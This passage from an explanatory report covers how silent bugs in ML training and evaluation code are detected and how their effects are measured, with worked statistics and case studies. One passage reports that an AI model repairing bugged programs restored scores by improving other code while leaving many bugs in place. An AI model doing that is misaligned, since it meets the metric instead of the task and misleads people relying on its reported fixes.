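Many of the bugs described so far were found by luck. BLOOM's developers noticed their drifting copies while investigating another error, and Shawn Presser found the missing 1 in compare_gan only after his group had broken up. A deliberate search is hard because nobody knows the correct score in advance. If a new model scores 66, correct code might have given 66 or 70. Every check therefore needs something else to compare with, such as a number calculated mathematically beforehand or a second program that should give the same result.

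*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the silent bugs in libraries such as PyTorch into nine kinds. For eight of them, no general rule separates a right result from a wrong one. A crash looks much the same in any program, but whether an output is wrong depends on what the function is for and the input it was given.

### Checks with a known answer

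Researchers can predict some values before training starts and check the network against them. An untrained network that sorts pictures into C classes should give each class a probability of about 1/C, so its cross-entropy loss should be close to ln C, which is 2.3 for ten classes. A first loss of 8 would mean that the network strongly favors some classes before it has learned anything from the data.

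Another check is to train the network repeatedly on a single batch. The network only has to memorise a few examples, so the loss should soon approach zero. If it doesn't, something is preventing the network from learning.

Gradients have a known answer too. A programmer can find the gradient for one weight without backpropagation by moving the weight a small distance h each way and measuring the change in the loss:

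∂L/∂w ≈ (L(w + h) − L(w − h)) / 2h

If L = w² and w = 3, a central difference with h = 0.01 gives (9.0601 − 8.9401)/0.02 = 6, which is the correct gradient. Hand-written gradient code that left out the factor of 2 would give 3. But this check doesn't test whether the loss itself is correct. The faulty averaging in Transformers would have passed it, because the code correctly computed the gradients of an incorrectly averaged loss.

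*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) measured how many bugs such checks catch. The torchtest2 program runs up to 18 checks on a model and one batch of data, usually in about a second. Gwardys put 17 kinds of silent bug into 103 healthy models and counted a bug as caught only if a tool flagged the altered model but not the original. The table shows the percentage of models in which each method caught the bug.

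| Inserted bug | torchtest2 | Memorising one batch |
|---|---|---|
| The learning rate is zero | 96 | 89 |
| Some gradients are not valid numbers | 96 | 98 |
| The optimizer never updates the last layer | 96 | 5 |
| The model ignores the marker for padding | 93 | 0 |
| Examples in a batch mix with one another | 65 | 0 |
| Dropout stays on after training | 3 | 0 |
| All 17 kinds | 78 | 24 |

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training and should stop afterwards. torchtest2 usually detected when dropout was still on after training, but gave only a warning because some programmers leave it on deliberately.

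Common advice is to check that a network can memorise one batch, but this test missed three-quarters of the bugs. It catches faults that stop the loss from falling, but a network can often learn despite other faults, as Madaline I did. torchtest2 also caught 78 per cent of the bugs in 191 further models, which Gwardys had not used while developing it.

One of its checks replaces the first example in a batch with a copy of the second and tests whether the model's outputs for the other examples change. They did in GCViT, an image model in the popular library timm. GCViT cuts each picture into windows and combines every window with a summary of the whole picture. For a batch of two pictures, A and B, with two windows each, the windows were in the order A, A, B, B but the summaries were in the order A, B, A, B, so the second window of A was combined with B's summary. The model's output for a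 picture therefore depended on the other pictures in the batch, which a loss curve would not have revealed.

### Two routes to the same result

If two programs should compute the same thing, a difference in their results may point to a bug. Comparing two number formats exposed the rounding errors in grokking, and comparing two libraries helped confirm the DeepSpeed bug that weakened supervised baselines.

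*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training on many GPUs. The reference is the same model, usually a smaller version, running on a single GPU, where there is less code to go wrong. Both programs start with the same weights and data and run one training step. TTrace then reassembles the results split across GPUs and compares them with the reference layer by layer.

Correct programs also differ slightly, because they add numbers in different orders. To find out how much difference to expect, TTrace runs the single-GPU program twice, the second time with random changes to the input about as large as BF16's rounding error. The gap between those two runs sets the threshold for each layer. In the cases the researchers plotted, ordinary rounding produced differences close to BF16's precision, while bugs produced differences about 100 times as large. To locate a bug, TTrace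 gives each part of both programs identical inputs, so that an early mistake can't spread to later parts.

The researchers reproduced 11 known bugs in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and a companion library, and TTrace detected all of them. It also found three new bugs in the latest versions, which NVIDIA confirmed. In one of these, copies of the normalisation weights stopped matching, much as they had in BLOOM.

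The method is also fast. One of the known bugs made the program look up the wrong numbers for some tokens. TTrace detected it in 54 seconds, whereas a developer watching the loss would have needed 4,000 training steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to see a 3 per cent gap.

When two routes give the same result, both may contain the same mistake, so agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found 31 new silent bugs in PyTorch, about three-quarters of them more than three years old. They had a language model read old bug reports, pick functions similar in purpose to the faulty ones and write tests for the same mistake, including a rule for the correct result. Comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 96 per cent of the new bugs. In one earlier bug of this type, a function changed a setting for the whole program as a side effect, whether it ran on a CPU or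 a GPU.

Faulty chips can cause silent errors even when the code is correct. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes GPUs at ByteDance that silently miscalculate, often only as they age and only on particular data, so they can pass general stress tests. The company's tool instead reruns the exact training work with the data that triggered the failure. It has dealt with 40 such incidents.

### Rules learned from healthy runs

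A training program often has no trusted second version to compare it with. Jiang and colleagues, who collected the 88 silent errors described earlier, built a tool called TrainCheck that checks a program against rules that healthy programs follow. It finds these rules by recording function calls and weight changes in well-tested example programs and looking for patterns that always hold. One rule might be that the weights change whenever the optimizer runs. TrainCheck also works out when each rule applies. For instance, copies of a layer on different GPUs must be identical only if the program is not supposed to split that layer.

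The researchers reproduced 20 real errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step after the fault first took effect. Tools that monitored the loss, accuracy and size of the gradients caught two, both in models that had stopped learning. In a small reproduction of the BLOOM bug, the optimizer first clipped the gradients in the second step and TrainCheck detected the bug in the third, while BLOOM's developers had needed ten days to detect the original.

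TrainCheck also helped to find six previously unknown bugs. On programs with no known bugs, its false alarm rate stayed below 2 per cent when it had five or six similar programs to learn from. Someone still has to sort through the alarms. For one of the new bugs, rules from a single example program produced 100 alarms, of which 48 were irrelevant. Some of the irrelevant alarms flagged the program for never calling a function that its type of model doesn't use.

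One of the two errors that TrainCheck missed made training stop too early, but every step before that was correct. The tool also checks only whether blocks of numbers are identical, not how large the numbers are, so it is poorly suited to finding rounding problems. If the example programs contain a bug, the tool will treat its effects as normal.

TrainCheck and torchtest2 mostly catch different bugs. Of the 20 errors in the TrainCheck experiment, 18 are public, and Gwardys judged that a tool that tests only the model could not catch 15 of those. These 15 were in data loading, compilers, communication between GPUs and the training loop. Of 28 reproduced PyTorch bugs from Stack Overflow, nine were silent, and such a tool could catch only three of those. Both collections are small, and the TrainCheck one is weighted towards faults in libraries and large systems. Still, they suggest that torchtest2's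 78 per cent applies to a minority of the silent bugs that programmers meet. TrainCheck covers more of them but needs a complete training program, whereas torchtest2 can test a model as soon as someone writes it.

### Departures from a predicted curve

Developers of large models can also compare a run with their own smaller runs. As they increase the compute C, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve, which over a limited range is roughly

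L = a · C^(−b)

where a and b are constants that the developers estimate from small runs. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute has cut the loss by 10 per cent, from 3.00 to 2.70 and then to 2.43. The next run should reach about 2.19. If it reaches only 2.30, it has done no better than a correct run with a third of its compute, and the developers have reason to look for a bug.

This check suits faults that appear or worsen at scale, such as mistakes in the code that connects GPUs. It misses a bug that was present in every run, because the bug raises the whole curve and the large run still falls on it. A departure from the curve may also have a cause other than a bug, such as a learning rate that doesn't suit the larger model. A loss far below the curve is as suspicious as one above it. In the expert-choice experiments, a loss 10 per cent too low was the sign that information was leaking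 from later tokens.

### Reading the answers

None of these methods checks the test itself. The most direct check is to read what the model wrote, as OpenAI's auditors and the CORE-Bench group did. Reviewing the questions may reveal a wrong answer key, but finding a grading mistake requires comparing a model's answer with the mark it received.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, had OpenAI's o1 model first review 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, together with the answer key and several models' answers. People then checked its judgements. About 30 of the questions were faulty, about 28 of them because of the grading. In one problem with prices written like "$0.25", the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Of the questions o1 flagged, 98 per cent were faulty.

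### Questions that strong models get wrong

Reading everything is too slow for a benchmark with thousands of questions, so Truong and colleagues used statistics to decide where to look first. Most benchmarks report one average score per model, which assumes that a single ability, θ, explains the results. If that is so, the probability of a right answer to a question of difficulty z follows the Rasch model, a standard formula from the study of school tests:

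p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

This probability rises with ability on every question. Models that get one question right should therefore tend to get the others right, and no two questions should be negatively correlated.

Suppose four models score 90, 80, 60 and 50 on a whole test. If only the two best models answer a certain question correctly, its correlation with the total score is 0.95. If only the two worst do, the correlation is −0.95, and the question is most likely faulty. A prompt in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench had such a fault. It asked, in heavy slang, for a stereotyped story about a "South Asian bird", meaning a woman. Models that missed the slang wrote harmless stories about birds and did better.

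The researchers applied this to nine benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 models for each. They ranked the questions by their average correlation with all the others and gave the 50 most suspicious in each benchmark to reviewers, who included two medical professionals and a native Thai speaker. In the benchmark with the highest hit rate, 42 of the 50 questions (84 per cent) were faulty. Stanford HAI gives 84 per cent as the result across all nine, but the paper says "up to" 84 per cent. Another group had already carefully revised GSM8K, but the screening still revealed 16 more faulty questions.

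Revising a benchmark can change its rankings drastically. On GSM8K, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the faulty questions were dealt with and second from the top afterwards. The best models answer nearly every question on this test correctly, so a few wrongly marked answers can probably move a model many places.

The screening needs many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training make similar mistakes. The screening can also flag a sound question that tests an unusual skill. It can't find impossible tasks, like many of those in OpenAI's audits, because if every model fails a question, the results don't vary and can't be correlated with anything.

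### Why do OpenAI's weights win?

A search for a bug usually starts with a puzzling result and a list of possible causes. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) describes a search that was still unresolved after several blog posts. He had trained his own versions of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Some predicted web text better than OpenAI's small model did, but all were worse at following instructions.

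To test this skill, Thomas fine-tuned each model on sample instructions until its loss on separate validation examples began to rise. He then had GPT-5.5 mark each model's answers out of 100. He first suspected dropout and the quality and amount of his training data. He set dropout aside because a model he had trained with it did badly.

ChatGPT found a bug in the test while reviewing Thomas's draft write-up of the first experiment. When the validation loss rose, the code was supposed to restore the weights from the previous round. But it had saved only a reference to the live weights, which kept changing. Restoring them did nothing, so Thomas had been testing every model after one round too many.

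He fixed the bug and tested all the models again. The table shows OpenAI's small model and four of his 14.

| Model | Loss on web text | Instruction score before | Instruction score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 3.50 | 26.7 | 26.1 |
| Thomas's model A | 3.42 | 19.3 | 18.1 |
| Thomas's model B | 3.42 | 14.7 | 20.7 |
| Thomas's model C | 3.67 | 20.7 | 19.5 |
| Thomas's model D | 3.94 | 13.7 | 8.9 |

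The bug was real, but it did not explain the puzzle. OpenAI's score hardly moved, since differences of a point or two are within the noise of the marking, while the scores of models B and D changed a great deal. Those changes don't measure the bug's effect, because Thomas also started using all of his validation data instead of the first five batches. He also suspects that he gave model B the wrong dropout setting in the earlier test.

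Next he tested the amount of training. OpenAI had probably used far more text than he had, perhaps going over it dozens of times. He trained one new model on twice as much text as before and another on the same text twice. Before training them, he wrote down a 90 per cent chance that both would predict web text better than his earlier models, and a 70 per cent chance that both would follow instructions better. The first prediction came true, with losses of about 3.33. On instructions they scored 18.8 and 18.5, above the 17.5 of model A, their closest relative, but below models B and C. When GPT-5.5 marked the same answers again, the gap to model A shrank for one and grew for the other. Thomas concluded that the gain was probably noise, though much longer training might still help.

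His next post went back to dropout, this time to the setting used in fine-tuning rather than in the original training. The gap may have nothing to do with a bug, since OpenAI used different training data, which Thomas has never seen.

### The full moon

In another case, a sudden drop in a neural network's score turned out not to be caused by a bug. Bartłomiej Cupiał and Maciej Wołczyk had a network that regularly scored about 5,000 points at NetHack, a dungeon game from the 1980s. One day it scored about 3,000. According to PulseAugur's *NetHack ML model performance plummets 40% due to mysterious bug*, an AI-written news summary, they went back to earlier code, restored their earlier software and rebuilt the system from scratch, but the score stayed low.

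NetHack reads the date from the computer's clock and plays slightly differently when the moon is full. Ars Technica's *What kind of bug would make machine learning suddenly 40% worse at NetHack?* (2024) reports that the moon was full in Kraków when the low scores began. The changes make the game easier overall, but they did not occur in the network's training, and a few unfamiliar events early on can lead to a long series of worse decisions.

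The game, the network and the training code were all working as intended. Going back to old code could not help, because it ran during the same phase of the moon. A drop of 40 per cent is as strong an anomaly as most bugs in this field produce, but it did not show what the cause was. A run that changes only the suspected cause, here the date on the clock, can settle such a case.

### Why flattering bugs survive

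Cupiał and Wołczyk rebuilt their system because the score had fallen. If it had jumped from 3,000 to 5,000, they might not have looked for a bug. Researchers are less likely to check a result that pleases them, whether it comes from a weak baseline or a bug, so they are more likely to find a bug that lowers a score than one that raises it.

This can reverse which kind of bug is more common. Suppose a program has 100 silent bugs, of which 90 lower its score and ten raise it. In each round of debugging, its developers find and fix 80 per cent of the remaining bugs that lower the score, but only 20 per cent of those that raise it. After two rounds, about four bugs that lower the score and six that raise it are left.

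In Thomas's test, three of the models lost between about four and five points after the repair, and he suspects, without much confidence, that the bug had been helping them. Nothing about their earlier scores had looked wrong. The padding bug in MIST, which improved results in chemistry, also went unnoticed while several teams built on the component.

It is hard to measure how strong this bias is, because bugs that no one looks for go unreported. Writing down predictions, as Thomas did, helps a little, because results that are better than expected then stand out too. But the known fixes are a skewed sample. Most of them raised a score, partly because bugs usually hurt performance and partly because people look for bugs when scores are low.

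## How is the effect of one bug measured?

The effect of a bug is the gap between two scores, one from the faulty code and one from code that differs only in the fix. A project's history rarely contains such a pair, because developers tend to change several things at once. Thomas, for example, fixed his test and enlarged his validation set in the same step, so his before and after scores don't isolate the bug's effect. To measure it, an engineer has to score the same weights again if the bug is in serving or evaluation, or train new ones if it is in training.

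### Scoring the same weights again

Regrading the saved answers is often enough to measure the effect of a grading mistake. Since the answers are identical, any change in the score comes from the grader. For a serving bug, the model has to generate new answers with both the old and the corrected code, using the same questions and settings. At temperatures above zero, answers vary from run to run even when the code doesn't change, so the engineer has to separate the effect of the fix from chance.

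A paired comparison, which looks at the change on each question, removes much of the noise. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right with the faulty code and 715 with the corrected code. If the two runs had used different questions, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2 percentage points, so the 1.5-point gain could easily be luck. When both runs use the same questions, only those whose result changed matter. If 20 went from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, chance would typically produce a gap of only about 0.5 points. The 1.5-point gain is three times that size, so it is unlikely to be luck.

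Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the number of questions a paired test needs. By the usual standard, a test should raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and detect a real difference 80 per cent of the time. The formula is then

n = 7.85 · (ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/K) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² is the variance of the true difference across questions. σ₁² and σ₂² are the noise from answering the same question again with each version of the code, and K is the number of answers per question. With an ω² of 1/9 and no answer noise, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, and detecting half that difference takes four times as many.

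Few benchmarks are that large, but collecting several answers to each question also makes smaller gaps detectable. In another of Miller's examples, a test has 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, and the answers are noisy. With one answer per question, the test can reliably detect only gaps of at least 13.2 points. With ten, it can detect gaps of 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports a larger benefit on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired test, but by only 2 to 4 points when the test paired the questions and averaged many answers. Pairing helps most when the models are similar, as the same weights under two versions of the serving code should be.

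Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. Testing at zero can also hide the bug. Anthropic's workaround for the missing token covered only a temperature of zero, so a test at that setting could have missed a fault that still affected other requests.

A bug may have done harm even if the test was too small to distinguish its effect from noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for testing changes that make a finished model run faster. The researchers first checked that their method found no difference when there was none. It then detected two shortcuts known to lower quality and ranked them correctly, although the researchers' predictions of the damage were off by about a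 factor of two. They called a change harmless only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for its effect lay within 0.3 rating points of zero.

### Training again with one change

To measure the effect of a training bug, an engineer trains one model with the faulty code and one with the corrected code, keeping everything else the same. One run of each is seldom enough, because the random seed also affects the result by setting the starting weights or the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. Changing only the seed moved the scores more than any change to the data or the training recipe that the researchers tried. They advise measuring this variation before testing any changes.

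If s is the standard deviation of the score between seeds, each version of the code needs about

n = 15.7 · s² / δ²

runs. *What Broke & Why* puts the number for reinforcement learning at 16 per version for a gain of 5 points and about 100 for a gain of 2 points. Those figures imply that scores vary by about 5 points between seeds. Supervised training can be much steadier, but three runs still give a poor estimate of the variation. To allow for this, *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) multiplies the standard error by 4.30 to get a 95 per cent interval from three seeds, where a large sample would need only 1.96.

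Researchers can pair runs by seed, much as they pair answers by question. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) compares network designs by training each with the same four seeds and taking the difference within each seed. The designs differed by 0.40 to 1.05 in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, while the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.08, so four seeds were enough to detect the differences. For smaller differences, pairing helps only if a seed that gives one version a better result tends to do the same for the other. If the correlation between the two versions' results is 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs needed.

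More test questions can't make up for too few training seeds. A huge test might show that one corrected model is better than one faulty model, but the corrected model may just have had a lucky seed. Wang makes the related point that judging a difference against the variation between training seeds can lead to a different conclusion than judging it against the variation between questions.

The engineer also has to consider settings chosen while the bug was present. If a bug halves every update to the weights, a developer who tries several learning rates will settle on one about twice as high as correct code needs. After the fix, that rate is too high, and the corrected program may score worse than the faulty one. Comparing the two versions with the old settings measures how the fix affects an existing training setup. To measure how much the bug limited the method's performance, the engineer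 has to tune both versions, with the same number of trials for each.

Tuning can affect results as much as a serious bug. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimizers and finds that fair tuning removes most of the speedup over AdamW that earlier papers had reported. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports that a supervised baseline scored 48.3 with the settings from the SRFT paper and 53.8 with those from LUFFY and ReLIFT. Neither run had a bug. The LUFFY and ReLIFT teams had used their settings with buggy libraries, so settings chosen for correct code might give a still higher score.

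### Separating two bugs

When a program has two bugs, an engineer measuring the effect of each needs scores with both bugs, with each bug alone, and with neither. Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B under all four conditions for the two bugs that had weakened the supervised baselines, using three seeds for each. The table gives the average score on six tests and the standard deviation across seeds.

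| | Loss-averaging bug present | Loss-averaging bug fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer bug present | 48.3 ± 0.8 | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimizer bug fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 | 54.0 ± 0.2 |

Fixing only the loss averaging gains 49.1 − 48.3 = 0.8 points, and fixing only the optimizer gains 53.4 − 48.3 = 5.1. Together these would make 5.9, but fixing both gains only 5.7. The difference is the interaction between the two fixes:

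54.0 − 53.4 − 49.1 + 48.3 = −0.2

Each fix is therefore worth 0.2 points less once the other is in place, so the credit depends on the order. The loss fix is worth 0.8 points if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, while the optimizer fix is worth 5.1 if first and 4.9 if second. Averaging over both orders gives 0.7 points for the loss fix and 5.0 for the optimizer fix, which add up to 5.7. Game theorists call such an average a Shapley value. Calculating it takes a lot of work when there are many bugs, because ten bugs have 1,024 combinations.

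Variation between seeds gives the optimizer's effect a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the measured effect of 5.1 points is almost certainly real. The standard error is about 0.7 points for the loss fix alone and for the interaction, so either effect could be zero. By the formula above, reliably detecting an effect of 0.8 points would take about 18 seeds per version.

### Bugs inserted on purpose

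Researchers can also add bugs to correct code, so that they know its score without the bugs. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) made 6,674 faulty versions of 222 machine-learning programs. An AI agent explored each program and inserted mistakes wherever they seemed plausible, from data loading to the final output. A script then ran each faulty version and accepted it only if it crashed or its score got worse by more than three standard deviations of the original's normal variation, or by at least 10 per cent where that variation was unknown.

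Since a batch of changes can include harmless ones, a second procedure tested each change separately. It first undid changes, starting with those most likely to matter, until the original score returned. Then it added each change on its own to the correct program and measured the effect. The result differs slightly from the effect of fixing one bug while others remain. In the two-bug example, adding only the loss bug to correct code lowers the score by 0.6 points, while fixing it in code that has both bugs raises the score by 0.8.

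Of the original 364 changes to 22 programs, 97 (27 per cent) made no material difference to the test score, although the agent had meant them to do damage. After filtering out nearly all of these, Wu and colleagues found that most of the remaining bugs had mild effects, below 0.1 on the task's own scale, or strong ones, between 0.1 and 1. Catastrophic effects, of 1 or more, were rare. These labels are comparable only within a task, because 0.1 is a lot for an accuracy between 0 and 1 but little for an error in dollars. In a separate set with 23 to 60 bugs per program, 1,042 of 1,068 bugs lowered the score or caused a crash on their own. The selection favoured harmful bugs, so these figures don't measure how much damage ordinary mistakes do.

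To measure how much of the damage a repair undoes, Wu and colleagues use

p = (repaired score − faulty score) / (original score − faulty score)

and treat results below 0 as 0 and above 1 as 1. If the original program scores 0.90, the faulty one 0.60 and the repaired one 0.84, the repair has undone 80 per cent of the damage. Simply dividing the repaired score by the original gives 93 per cent, but by that measure the faulty program would already be at 67 per cent. Applied to the Limozin results, the formula gives 89 per cent for the optimizer fix alone and 14 per cent for the loss fix alone. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent because of the interaction.

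Wu and colleagues then asked 14 AI models to repair the 22 programs without seeing the originals. A full repair had to bring the score to at least 99 per cent of the original and fix every bug, as judged by another AI model. The table shows the two best models. The average score is a share of the original program's score, capped at 100 per cent.

| Bugs per program | Opus 5.5, full repairs | Opus 5.5, average score | Sonnet 5.5, full repairs | Sonnet 5.5, average score |
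|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 31.8% | 88.4% | 27.3% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 92.2% | 31.8% | 86.4% |
| 23–60 | 9.1% | 77.8% | 0% | 64.3% |

Each model tried each task once, so one task changes its success rate by 4.5 percentage points, and small differences mean little. The difference between restoring a program's score and fixing all its bugs is much larger. With ten bugs per program, Opus 5.5 brought the score back to the required level in 64 per cent of tasks but fixed every bug in only 14 per cent. It made up for the remaining bugs by improving other parts of the program. With one bug per program, its finished version beat the original in 14 of the 22 competitions the tasks came from. A restored score is therefore weak evidence that the bugs are gone, and a gain after a general clean-up can't be attributed to the bug fixes alone.

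The models fixed fewer of the bugs that harmed only the final test predictions and left the validation score unchanged. One such bug shifted the labels by one place, which lowered the test score to 0.017 while the validation score stayed at 0.953.

### From loss to compute

A drop in loss from 2.52 to 2.50 means little to most readers. Researchers often translate it into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. This requires the kind of curve that developers use to predict a run's loss from its compute C, with a floor added:

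L = E + A · C^(−α)

E is the floor that the loss approaches with unlimited compute, A sets the height of the curve, and α sets how quickly the loss falls towards the floor. Solving for C gives the compute needed to reach any loss above E. If L₁ is the loss with the bug and L₂ the loss without it, A cancels out and

gain = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

Take an invented case in which E is 1.7, α is 0.15 and a fix lowers the loss from 2.52 to 2.50. The gain is (0.82/0.80)^(1/0.15), or about 1.18. The fix is worth 18 per cent more compute, although the loss fell by less than 1 per cent. Other constants give other answers for the same drop in loss:

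| | E = 0 | E = 1.7 | E = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.10 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| α = 0.15 | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| α = 0.30 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.14 |

The table overstates the uncertainty for a careful study, because the nine curves can't all fit one set of runs. A higher floor leaves less loss to remove, so the fitted α is larger. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that two influential studies of scaling used different formulas, one with a floor and one without. For a small effect close to the measured runs, the gain depends on the slope of the curve. In the invented case, a curve without a floor would need an α of about 0.048 to have the same slope near a loss of 2.51, and it would again give a gain of 1.18.

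Extrapolating far beyond those runs, or borrowing constants from another project, can make the estimate wrong. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) uses a floor of 0.72. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, found a floor of 2.365 with different data and models. Using 2.365 in the invented case, with α kept at 0.15, would give a gain of 2.5 instead of 1.18.

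Chudnovsky and colleagues used this method to study a problem much like a faulty data loader. They trained models on text in which a tenth of the tokens came from repeated documents, and varied how often each document recurred. At the most harmful settings, the loss rose by only about 2 to 4 per cent. But their largest model, with 344 million weights, did no better than one trained without repetition using 67 per cent of the compute. They fitted the three constants of their curve to six runs, so they treat the percentages as estimates.

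Chudnovsky and colleagues measured how much less compute the clean method would need to match the faulty run. By this measure, the clean method is about 1.5 times as efficient. One could instead measure how much more compute the faulty method would need to match the clean run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) points out that both definitions are valid but give different numbers if the gain changes with scale.

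To convert a gain in benchmark score into an equivalent amount of compute, researchers need to know how scores on that benchmark rise with compute. Limozin and colleagues didn't measure this, so the 5.7 points from their two fixes have no known compute equivalent.

### Why a small model may mislead

Retraining a large model several times is too expensive for most teams, so they measure the effect on a small one. The looped-transformer study, for instance, ran extra seeds only at its smallest model size. But a compute-equivalent gain measured at one scale holds only for that scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number.

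The gain from an improvement can shrink or grow with model size. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers*, the advantage of the best optimizers over AdamW shrank as models grew, to only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that a better way of dividing compute between model size and data gave a gain of 1.75 times at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 times at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model.

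The harm from repeated text also grew with model size when measured in compute. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the worst setting wasted 19 per cent of the compute in their smallest model, which had 34 million weights, and 33 per cent in their largest. Their fitted curve implies that the same settings raised the loss by about 0.17 in the small model and 0.08 in the large one, so the harm shrank when measured in loss. The measures differ because a larger model needs more compute for each further reduction in loss. The most harmful number of repeats also fell, from about 1,400 to 155, so a developer who tested only the small model's worst case would have missed the large model's.

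The effect of a bug can also depend on scale for other reasons. A mistake that weakens the signal in every layer does more harm in a deeper network, which may be why BigGAN-Deep never worked in compare_gan. A mistake in how the learning rate changes with model size can leave small runs unharmed, and *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) notes that scaling such settings wrongly makes the whole curve of loss against compute worse. Other bugs can't occur in a small run. The copies in BLOOM drifted apart only because its layers were split across several GPUs, so a test on one GPU would have shown no effect from that bug.

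## When is a fix a repair, and when is it a new method?

A controlled experiment can show how much a change to the code improves a score, but not whether the change is a repair or algorithmic progress. One test, which follows from the definition of a repair, is whether the change made the code match its authors' stated intention or changed that intention. Adding the missing 1 to compare_gan is clearly a repair, because Google's library was supposed to reproduce BigGAN, which has the 1.

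Authors often don't record what they intended, so a second test is whether the change would also improve a correct implementation of the old method. A new method should, but a repair wouldn't, because the correct implementation already works that way. For example, the line that Shawn Presser added to compare_gan would not have improved DeepMind's own BigGAN.

The reinforcement learning algorithms that correct for the mismatch between training and text-generation software deliberately use a different formula, so they are new methods rather than repairs. But most of their advantage disappeared in FP16, so much of their benefit came from working around a fault.

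The second question can distinguish a repair from a new method only if "the old method" means the method as its authors described it. Otherwise, anyone could call the lack of an improvement a fault, and every new method would count as a repair.

### R2D2 and the agent's memory

Some commentators cite R2D2, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, as an example of a capability that a bug had crippled until someone made a small fix. Kapturowski et al. report in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games and was the first agent to exceed human-level performance in 52 of them.

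R2D2 has a recurrent network, which keeps a list of numbers called the recurrent state and updates it after every screen. This state is the agent's memory of the game so far. Like many agents, R2D2 also uses experience replay, which means it stores what happened in past games and trains on short excerpts from them. An excerpt usually begins in the middle of a game, so the programmer has to choose how the code sets the recurrent state at that point.

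The simplest choice is to set the starting state to zero, as if the game had just begun. Suppose the agent picks up a key at step 900 and trains on steps 1,000 to 1,080. Starting from zero, the network has to evaluate each move without any memory of the key. It gets little practice using old memories, and it trains on memory states that rarely occur in real play.

R2D2 combines two remedies. It saves the recurrent state during play and loads it at the start of the excerpt. This stored state is out of date because the network's weights have changed since the game. R2D2 therefore also uses burn-in, which first runs the current network over the steps just before the excerpt, without learning from them, so that the state can adjust.

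The R2D2 paper includes an ablation on tasks in DMLab, a set of three-dimensional game environments. The researchers measured how far the network's estimates of future reward on replayed excerpts differed from those it would make with an up-to-date state. Zero starting states gave the largest errors. Burn-in alone reduced the errors early in an excerpt, stored states helped more, and combining the two gave the most robust improvement in scores. This is good evidence that the starting state matters, but it doesn't explain the fourfold gain on Atari. The previous record-holder on Atari had no recurrent memory, so R2D2 can't be described as a repaired version of that agent.

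"Bug" is also the wrong word for the zero starting state, which Hausknecht and Stone (2015) had used knowingly in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*. They compared it with replaying whole games from the beginning and carrying the state forward. They noted that zeroing makes it harder to learn connections longer than the excerpt, but the two methods performed about equally well, so they chose the simpler one. Their tests may have hidden this disadvantage, because in most Atari games the last four screens contain nearly everything a player needs to know, so a long memory helps little.

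Replacing the zero state therefore changed the intended method and improved code that had implemented the old method correctly. The same edit would have been a repair if a programmer had meant to load the stored state but had reset it by accident. The correction to the replay code in Liu's homework exercise was a repair, because the code had departed from the algorithm.

The remedies also have drawbacks, which is another sign of a design choice. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow*, give R2D2's original settings as 40 steps of burn-in for every 80 steps of training, so a third of the image processing in each update goes to steps from which the agent learns nothing. They propose a different compromise, in which a fixed image network supplies the memory's inputs. Because that network never changes, its stored outputs don't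 go out of date, and the program needs to compute them only once.

### Random Network Distillation

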